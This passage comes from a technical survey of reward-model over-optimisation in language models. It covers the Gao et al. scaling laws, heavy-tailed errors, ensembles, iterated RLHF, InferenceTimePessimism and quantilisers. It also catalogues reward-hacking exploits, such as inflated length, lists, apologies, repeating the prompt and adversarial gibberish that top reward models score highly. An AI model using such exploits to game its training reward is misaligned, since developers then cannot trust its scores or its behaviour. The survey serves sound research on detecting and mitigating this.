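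Qian and colleagues also review proofs that accurate prediction on average is not enough for offline design. One, by Balkanski and Singer, concerns minimizing bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn any function in a certain class accurately on average from a moderate number of samples, and could easily find its minimum by querying the function. But no algorithm that has only the samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because almost every sample looks the same whichever function in the class produced it, while the location of the minimum differs between functions.

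Qian and colleagues prove that it is enough for the learned gradient to be accurate along the path the search takes. For a bowl-shaped function, let D be the width of the search space, G the steepest true gradient, T the number of steps and z the largest gradient error on the path. Averaging the points on the path then gives a result within

(G + z) · D/√T + z · D

of the minimum. With D = G = 1, z = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.06. More steps reduce the first term but not the second. The path depends on the learned model, so nobody can measure z from the table alone. Qian and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a motivation for UGTL, which has no such guarantee.

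## Reward models under optimisation, 2022 to 2026

Unlike a protein's binding strength, the quality of a language model's answer cannot be measured with an instrument. People find it hard to score a single answer and easier to say which of two they prefer, so developers train reward models on comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

A person reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the learned scores of the two answers into a probability for that choice:

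probability that A wins = 1/(1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1 and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log(predicted probability of the person's choice). When A leads by 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The test loss is the same average over comparisons held out from training.

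When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the median or minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless, since each model may have a different constant. They therefore add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

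A developer can use the finished reward model for best-of-n or for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), slightly changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats thousands of times. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which the reward model rated the sentiment of a text. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually high, and the language model learned to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

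### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Let q be the language model before optimisation and p the optimised policy. Researchers usually measure the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) · log[p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the answers that the optimised policy generates, whereas the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. If a policy generates only answers from the top 1% of q, in their original proportions, every ratio is 100, so the coverage coefficient is 100 and the KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6.

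For best-of-n, KL depends only on n if no two answers tie. Let u be the share of the reference distribution that scores lower than a given answer. The density ratio at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, by the same calculation as for the largest of n errors in Q-learning. The average of log u over the selected answers is −1/n. Therefore

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper limit for real language models, which can produce the same answer twice.

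Reinforcement learning has no such formula, and KL generally grows as training continues. Developers often subtract a multiple of KL from the average score that training maximises. This KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the answers that the reward model scores accurately.

### A large model in place of human judges

People had often noticed over-optimisation in language models, but measuring it properly would have required a very large number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as the true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models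 against the smaller reward models and recorded how the true value changed as KL divergence increased.

True value first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: true value = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true value = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method, and the scale starts from zero for the original policy. For example, for best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the slope, a − 2b·d, is zero at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where the true value peaks at a²/(4b) = 1.25.

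| Candidates, n | KL | d | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The true value falls slowly as candidates are added because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Halving b would double the highest true value to 2.5, but reaching it would take 200 billion candidates, too many to draw in practice.

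For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the strength of different methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true value against the reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

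Many formulas can fit a curve that rises and falls, so the best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it extrapolated well. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in an experiment up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score, so the gap between that score and the true value is harder to forecast than the true value itself.

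One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 candidates, a reward model with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which the 6-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement scored at 0.48. From 100, the small model selected an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the large model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Individual prompts therefore need not follow the average curve, and the large model also makes mistakes. The experiments measure over-optimisation relative to the large model's scores, so they miss any difference between those scores and what people want.

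### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the highest true value from a reward model's size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones, since four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

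Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. Average accuracy may therefore be a rough guide when comparing reward models of the same kind.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between score and true value was almost the same for both.

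"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) found that a KL penalty allowed a higher reward model score at a given KL without a measurable gain in true value, so it had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Why noise alone cannot cause the fall

If true values are normally distributed and each score adds an independent normal error, the shrinkage formula gives the average true value as a straight-line function of the score, with a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.5 and a mean of zero, answers scored at 4 are worth 2 on average and answers scored at 6 are worth 3. The shortfall grows from 2 to 3, but the average true value still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds if the errors are small and bounded instead of normal.

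Since true value did fall, the errors must have been of another kind. Gao and colleagues think that optimisation mainly moved the answers away from those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation would then produce answers far beyond the length at which more length stops helping. They link the b term to this shift, and they link ordinary noise to part of the gap that the a term leaves between score and true value. The explanation fits their finding that larger reward models, which are probably more robust, have a smaller b. But they did not vary the shift separately, so the explanation remains an inference.

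### Errors with heavy tails

The errors might also be heavy-tailed, which would make extreme values too common. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive k. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal distributions are not. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the scores of the original policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy.

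To construct such a policy, pick a high threshold t. Let P(t) be the chance that the original policy's answer scores above it. Raise that chance to 1/t and keep all other proportions the same. The average score rises by about 1 or more, because a score of at least t now occurs once in t answers. The KL cost is roughly

(1/t) · log[(1/t)/P(t)]

If P(t) = 1/t³, this is 2·log(t)/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. If P(t) = e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the expression approaches 1. The table gives the exact values.

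| Threshold t | KL, P(t) = 1/t³ | Coverage coefficient, P(t) = 1/t³ | KL, P(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 101 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 | 1.000 |

The average score rises by about 1.5 in every row of the power-law case. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true values are not heavy-tailed, the average true value returns to the original policy's as KL goes to zero. A KL penalty hardly discourages such a policy. Some newer methods instead penalise the coverage coefficient, which does reflect the change.

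The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would grow together. Capping the score prevents the problem, but a cap can misrepresent the goal when true values are also heavy-tailed, as a trading program's profits are.

They also prove that the true value of the best policy can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This holds when neither the errors nor the true values are heavy-tailed, the errors are independent of the true values, true value has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously.

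Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of two open reward models are heavy-tailed. When they used one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores were close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of text were also close to normal with the other model, but the result for Starling was ambiguous. An optimised search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. Writing the best string 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average score. This suggests that the errors are not heavy-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

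So independence is probably the condition that fails. A variant of an example by Kwa and colleagues shows how true value can then fall as the score rises. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model's score equals an answer's true value, unless that value lies between −2 and 0, in which case the model adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value and have no heavy tail. Answers that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average −0.43, because very few answers have a true value above 4 and nearly all that score that high are overrated.

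Gao and colleagues' account is compatible with this one, because exploiting a reward model's preference for length or formatting often makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues leave open another possibility, that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavy-tailed errors and the open reward models do not.

### Combining several reward models

If the errors differ from one reward model to the next, a developer can train several and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five reward models that differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order of their training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true values. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of its choices, because human judges disagree at about that rate.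 They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final true value over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with reversed labels, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. True value never fell when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did fall when they used the mean score with reversed labels.

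In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the rest with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited how much the answers improved. The KL penalty was more effective here than in Gao and colleagues' results, though it worked best with an ensemble.

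Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained language models from five random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations in accuracy of about one percentage point or less. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers among the same 16 candidates more than half the time, and their scores diverged further as reinforcement learning went on.

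A larger reward model then scored summaries selected by best-of-n against summaries from the original policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when best-of-n used a single reward model. An ensemble of five reward models that shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. The second ensemble takes far more compute because it requires five pretraining runs instead of one.

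Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the answers in one set of human comparisons used a list, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward models rated factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Every member of the ensemble scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise summarises the evidence as showing that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, especially when labels are noisy, but do not eliminate it.

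The model used to judge the answers can share the reward models' errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge, trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. A separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### New comparisons on the optimised answers

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the answers that the optimised policy now writes, retrain the reward model and optimise again. This brings the new answers into the reference distribution, much as KataGo's self-play does with positions. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same a and b every time, the total is

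k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d · (a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so later rounds are worth less and less.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round and using a large reward model to label them. In the first round, true value fell below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, true value stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth under all the settings they used.

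The best version trained each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restarted the language model from its original weights each round. Training on only the newest comparisons did less well. Continuing from the previous round's language model did worst, because a model that had already over-optimised did not recover. This result differs from Gao and colleagues' assumption that the effects of successive rounds add up, but it is not a fair test of their formula, because the formula divides one fixed distance into short rounds, whereas each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds was long enough to over-optimise by itself.

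Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the true values. The two averages moved closer together over the rounds, but the distributions still diverged at high KL, which comparing only the averages would not have shown.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Waiting for optimisation to expose a reward model's errors is slow, so a developer can look for them directly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers that one reward model scores above average and another scores very low. When two reward models disagree this strongly, the answer is usually bad. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05, compared with −0.70 among the adversarial answers). This may explain why subtracting disagreement from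 every score is only partly effective.

The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one and the judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rates in the table are based on human judges, who rated 50 examples for each method.

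| Reward model | Adversarial answers | Answers from ordinary over-optimisation | An error that the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | High scores for long answers with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | High scores for answers without punctuation |

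These models failed despite their size and good test results. The middle column shows how much an adversary differs from an ordinary optimiser. Bukharin and colleagues found that a language model trained for three times the optimal duration often still wrote good answers, with quirks such as too much formatting. In a separate experiment with a reward model as the judge, only 1.3% of such answers scored above average despite being among the worst, compared with all of the adversarial answers.

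Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 training pairs in which an ordinary answer ranks above an adversarial one, then training the model again from the start. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning against the repaired reward model kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as before, though the highest true value it reached was only slightly better. The whole procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 processors instead of 224.

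The repaired model could withstand optimisation for longer, but its accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would not have shown the size of that improvement. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar. The method cannot find an answer that both reward models overrate, a limitation it shares with ensembles. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others, as the later attacks on KataGo showed.

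Work in 2026 still reports simple errors of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes updating the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the language model's internal activations. In an illustration with 16 answers, these activations clearly differed between over-optimised and normal answers.

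Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that better reasoning does not necessarily make them more robust to optimisation.

### Scoring each step of a solution

In mathematics, a language model often writes a solution in steps, and a trained verifier can score each unfinished solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the common way to search with such a verifier, step-level beam search:

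1. Generate K candidates for the next step.
2. Score each resulting partial solution and keep the best b.
3. Continue each of these in K/b different ways, and repeat until the solutions are complete.

A search guided by a verifier can select an error at every step. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1% chance of being a wrong step that the verifier rates above all the correct ones. A search that draws eight candidates and keeps the highest-rated one selects an error 7.7% of the time at each step, and at least once in ten steps 55% of the time. If it keeps the top four instead, it loses every correct path at a step only when at least four candidates are overrated, which happens less than once in a million steps.

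*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, and concludes that beam search reduces over-optimisation without removing it. The example also makes beam search look more reliable than it is. Candidates that continue the same partial solution resemble one another, so a verifier that overrates one may overrate several. An overrated solution that survives alongside correct ones can still be selected if the verifier makes the final choice. More complex searches can help if they make the verifier more accurate or its scores less variable, but they still favour the candidates it overrates.

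### Optimising without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a reward model. As before, the best policy under a KL penalty makes p(x) proportional to q(x) · exp(β · s(x)). Rearranging this gives the score that would have produced a given policy p:

s(x) = (1/β) · log[p(x)/q(x)] + a constant for the prompt

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model to make the recorded choices probable. The language model's probabilities then define the learned score.

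The comparisons leave much undetermined. If people preferred A to B, the loss depends only on A's density ratio divided by B's. Doubling A's probability and cutting B's to a fifth raises this quotient tenfold. Halving A's probability and cutting B's to a twentieth does the same, so the loss is identical. In the second case, the probability taken from A and B must go to other answers, which people may never have compared.

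*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Over-optimisation appeared consistently across the methods and sizes. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in them.

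## Bounds on safe selection, 2025 to 2026

Experiments can compare ways of selecting answers, but they can't show how much better any method could do with the same reward model. Huang and colleagues asked what answer quality a method can guarantee when the developer knows only the reward model's average error, written e². They consider one prompt at a time and let the method draw and score any number of answers, without access to their true values.

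The guarantee limits regret relative to a comparison policy. C is now the coverage coefficient of that comparison policy rather than of the policy doing the selecting. For example, if one in 16 of the language model's answers is correct, a policy that writes only the correct ones, in their usual proportions, has C = 16.

### A limit on every method

Huang and colleagues prove that for any C of at least 16 (up to the largest value the language model allows), every method has some problem on which

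regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · e²)

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a language model's answers fall into 16 equally likely groups, and the reward model gives every answer the same score. That score is correct for 15 of the groups and 0.04 too low for the other. The average squared error, e², is 0.04²/16 = 0.0001, and a policy that always picks from the better group has C = 16. Because the scores are identical, a method has no way to identify the better group. Its probabilities for the groups add up to 1, so it picks at least one group no more than a sixteenth of the time. If that is the better group, the regret is at least 0.04 × 15/16 = 0.0375, close to √(C · e²) = 0.04. The theorem's constant is smaller, but the theorem applies to any language model, including one whose answers don't divide into equal groups.

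More computation cannot reduce this loss, because the missing information is about true values. Reducing the loss requires a more accurate reward model, which lowers e², or a language model that writes good answers more often, which lowers C.

### Too few candidates or too many

For best-of-n with true values between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that, leaving out a constant factor,

regret ≤ C · log(1/e²)/n + √(n · e²)

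The second term is the Cauchy–Schwarz limit on the shortfall of best-of-n. It rises with n because a larger sample includes worse errors.

The first term falls with n because a larger sample includes better answers. C is the average density ratio over the comparison policy's answers, so at most a fraction C/M of those answers have a density ratio above M. With M = n/log(1/e²), a sample of n answers is enough to imitate the comparison policy almost perfectly on the remaining answers. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer in the sample, so its average score is at least as high as the imitation's.

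With C = 16 and e² = 0.0001, log(1/e²) is 9.2, and the formula gives these limits.

| Candidates, n | Loss from missing good answers | Loss from the reward model's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 950 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The best n is about 950, where the limit is 0.46, compared with an optimal rate, √(C · e²), of 0.04. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best-of-n limit at the best n is proportional to the cube root of C · e², so the ratio between the limit and the optimal rate grows as the reward model improves. Cutting the average error a hundredfold divides the optimal rate by 10 but the best-of-n limit by only about 4.6.

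Best-of-n can do about as badly as this upper limit allows. For each n, Huang and colleagues constructed a problem with rare, overrated answers on which its regret is at least about √(n · e²). They also found problems on which any method limited to n candidates has a regret of at least about 1/n. The first bound rises with n and the second falls, and they meet when n is 1 divided by the cube root of e², where both equal the cube root of e². With e² = 0.0001, that is a regret of about 0.046 at n = 22, ignoring constants and logarithms. C is nearly constant in these problems, so the optimal rate is about 0.01. No single n does better than the cube root of e² on every problem, although best-of-n may do much better on a particular problem.

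### When best-of-n is enough

Best-of-n has a better guarantee if the comparison policy's highest density ratio is small, and not only its average. Call the highest ratio C_max. If n is at least C_max, then, again without constants,

regret ≤ exp(−n/C_max) + √(n · e²)

With C_max = 16 and e² = 0.0001, 74 candidates give a limit of about 0.10, much closer to the optimal 0.04.

The average and highest density ratios are equal on tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, because a policy that produces only the correct answers, in their usual proportions, makes each of them more likely by the same factor. The two can differ widely when answers vary in quality. Suppose a language model produces an excellent kind of answer 0.16% of the time and the comparison policy produces it 16% of the time. That answer has a density ratio of 100, while the average, C, is only about 17.

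### Charging for the coverage coefficient

In best-of-n, the same number determines how many good answers the search finds and how strongly it favours the highest scores. Huang and colleagues separate these in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It approximates the policy p that maximises

average score − (α/2) · (C_p − 1)

where C_p is the coverage coefficient of p itself and α sets the strength of the penalty. They define the chi-squared divergence between p and the reference distribution q as half of C_p − 1, so this is a chi-squared penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

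p(x)/q(x) = (s(x) − λ)/α

for answers that score above a threshold λ, and zero for the rest. The value of λ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw n answers from the language model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the threshold λ at which the average of (s − λ)/α over the n answers is 1, counting negative values as zero.
3. Draw another n answers, and give each a weight of (s − λ)/α, or zero if it scores below the threshold.
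4. Go through these answers in order. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.

The last step is rejection sampling, which produces answers in the desired proportions without listing every answer the model could write. If the algorithm accepts none of the candidates, it returns one more ordinary answer.

Suppose a language model writes five answers equally often. The table shows how often the ideal policy returns each one.

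| Score | α = 0.02, threshold 0.90 | α = 0.1, threshold 0.65 | α = 0.3, threshold 0.325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 30% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee comes from dividing the regret into three parts and limiting each:

- The reward model may underrate the comparison policy, by at most √(C · e²) on average.
- The comparison policy may have a higher average score than p, but by no more than (α/2) · (C − C_p), because p has the highest score after the penalty.
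- The reward model may overrate p, by at most √(C_p · e²). This is the geometric mean of α · C_p and e²/α, so it cannot exceed their ordinary mean, (α/2) · C_p + e²/(2α).

When the three limits are added, C_p cancels:

regret ≤ √(C · e²) + αC/2 + e²/(2α)

A policy that favours rare answers has a larger C_p, and the reward model may overrate it by more. The chi-squared penalty rises with C_p fast enough to offset this extra overrating, so the final limit does not depend on which answers p favours. With α = √(e²/C), the limit is 2 · √(C · e²), which matches the lower bound for all methods up to a constant factor.

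In the running example, α is 0.0025 and the limit for the ideal policy is 0.08. The sampling steps multiply this limit by a further constant and need roughly 6,000 candidates, whereas best-of-n performs best with 950. For the same α, the guarantee also holds with any larger number of candidates, but true value can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

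A KL penalty makes p(x) proportional to q(x) · exp(s(x)/α). A policy can have a tiny KL divergence and an enormous coverage coefficient, as in the case of heavy-tailed scores, so a small KL divergence does not limit how much the reward model overrates the policy. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof, by several of the same researchers, that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the optimal rate no matter how strong it is.

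It can fail even when scores are bounded. The example below has C = 16 and e² = 0.0001, and each penalty uses the strength that maximizes average true value.

| Kind of answer | Share of ordinary answers | True value | Score | Share with KL penalty | Share with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 93.74% | 0 | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| Good | 6.25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76% | 99.7% |
| Overrated | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 12% | 0.3% |

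The regret is 0.12 with the KL penalty and 0.002 with the chi-squared penalty. The KL policy makes good answers 97 times as common relative to poor ones. Overrated answers score twice as high as good ones, so the KL policy multiplies their frequency by 97², or about 9,400. Weaker optimisation would leave more poor answers, and stronger optimisation would produce more overrated ones. The chi-squared policy makes good answers 16 times as common and overrated answers 32 times as common.

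The exponential weights also mean that rejection sampling can require many candidates. With α = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, the density ratio under a KL penalty can reach exp(10), about 22,000, and sampling needs a similar number of candidates. Under a chi-squared penalty, the ratio is at most 11.

### Results and tuning

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with several language models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 answers to each prompt and drew repeated samples from them. With the small reward model OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising.

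The table gives results for the language model Mistral-7B with a budget of 8,192 candidates. Each figure is the change in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of ordinary answers. The columns are four reward models, from smallest to largest.

| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2% | +25.4% | +57.3% | +53.2% |
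| MATH, best-of-n | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +10.3% | +46.2% | +129.6% | +91.4% |

Pessimism prevented the losses with OASST but reduced the gain with ARMO-RM. On one GSM8K problem, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so a large enough best-of-n search would always get that problem right. Pessimism hurts performance only when the reward model makes no harmful errors among the answers it scores highest.

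The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses the best α for that method but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well. Huang and colleagues expected this, because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, and best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. They ran a small test on open-ended questions, where the difference should be larger, but the results were too noisy to show whether either method was better.

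The ideal α depends on C and e², which a developer usually doesn't know, but the limit rises slowly as α moves away from the ideal. In the running example, an α four times too large or too small raises the limit from 0.08 to 0.125, and an α ten times too large or too small raises it to 0.24. In the experiments, InferenceTimePessimism over-optimised less than best-of-n over a fairly wide range of α, but it usually needed tuning to avoid over-optimisation completely. Huang and colleagues recommend making n as large as the budget allows and tuning only α. Tuning still requires some prompts with known true values, which a developer could also use to choose n for best-of-n.

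### Counting wins instead of value

Adam Block, one of Huang's co-authors, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block point out that reward models learn from comparisons between answers, and that developers often evaluate chat models by comparisons too. They therefore replace all three quantities in the earlier analysis.

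| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true value | Win rate against ordinary answers |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared error, e² | Pairwise error, ε |
| Distance of the comparison policy | Coverage coefficient, C | Excess probability, E_M |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

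The win rate is the chance that a selected answer has a higher true value than a fresh answer from the language model, with a tie counting as half a win. The pairwise error ε measures how often the reward model and the true values disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. A reversed choice counts as 1, and a pair that only one of them treats as a tie counts as ½. The excess probability is

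E_M = Σ q(x) · max(0, p(x)/q(x) − M)

where p is the comparison policy. It is the amount of probability that p gives to answers beyond M times their usual frequency. In the example of the brilliant answer with a density ratio of 100, E_50 is 0.0016 × 50 = 0.08. A policy that can make answers at most 50 times likelier can produce that answer only 8% of the time, and the comparison policy produces it 16% of the time.

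Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε)

They also prove that for any method and any ε below ½, there is a problem with a pairwise error of at most ε on which the loss is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε + E_M over all M. This lower bound assumes that no single answer has positive probability, which is an idealisation for language models. The upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so no method can have a much better guarantee than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

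The conclusion changes mainly because a win rate does not measure the size of an error. The hardest problems for best-of-n under squared error contain rare answers that the reward model overrates by a carefully chosen amount. Under a win rate, selecting one of these answers loses at most one win, however bad the answer is. If 0.01% of answers are worthless and the reward model ranks them first, ε is about 0.0002, and best-of-100 selects one at most 1% of the time.

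A small error on one measure does not guarantee a small error on the other. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking and ε unchanged but can greatly increase e². Tiny random errors can reorder answers that are almost equally good, which gives a small e² and a large ε.

The new result therefore does not overturn the earlier one. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not, in general, limit how much average true value can be lost. For example, a method that writes a better answer 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%. Win rate is a reasonable measure for chat answers when the only evidence is people's preferences, but a poor one when a single bad choice can do serious harm.

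If evaluators compare the selected answers with those of another model, the limit on losses from the reward model's errors is multiplied by L, the highest ratio of an answer's probability under that model to its probability under the original language model. For long answers from a much stronger model, L could be so large that the guarantee is useless.

### A quantiliser for language models

Best-of-n still over-optimises under a win rate if n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw n answers and return a random one from the highest-scoring n/M. This is a quantiliser with q = 1/M. They derived it by maximising the average score minus a penalty on E_M, which measures how much probability answers receive beyond M times their original probability. Scores lie between 0 and a known maximum, and the penalty per unit of this excess equals that maximum, so making an answer more than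 M times likelier never improves the result of this calculation.

The loss of win rate is at most a constant times

E_M + M · ε + 1/n

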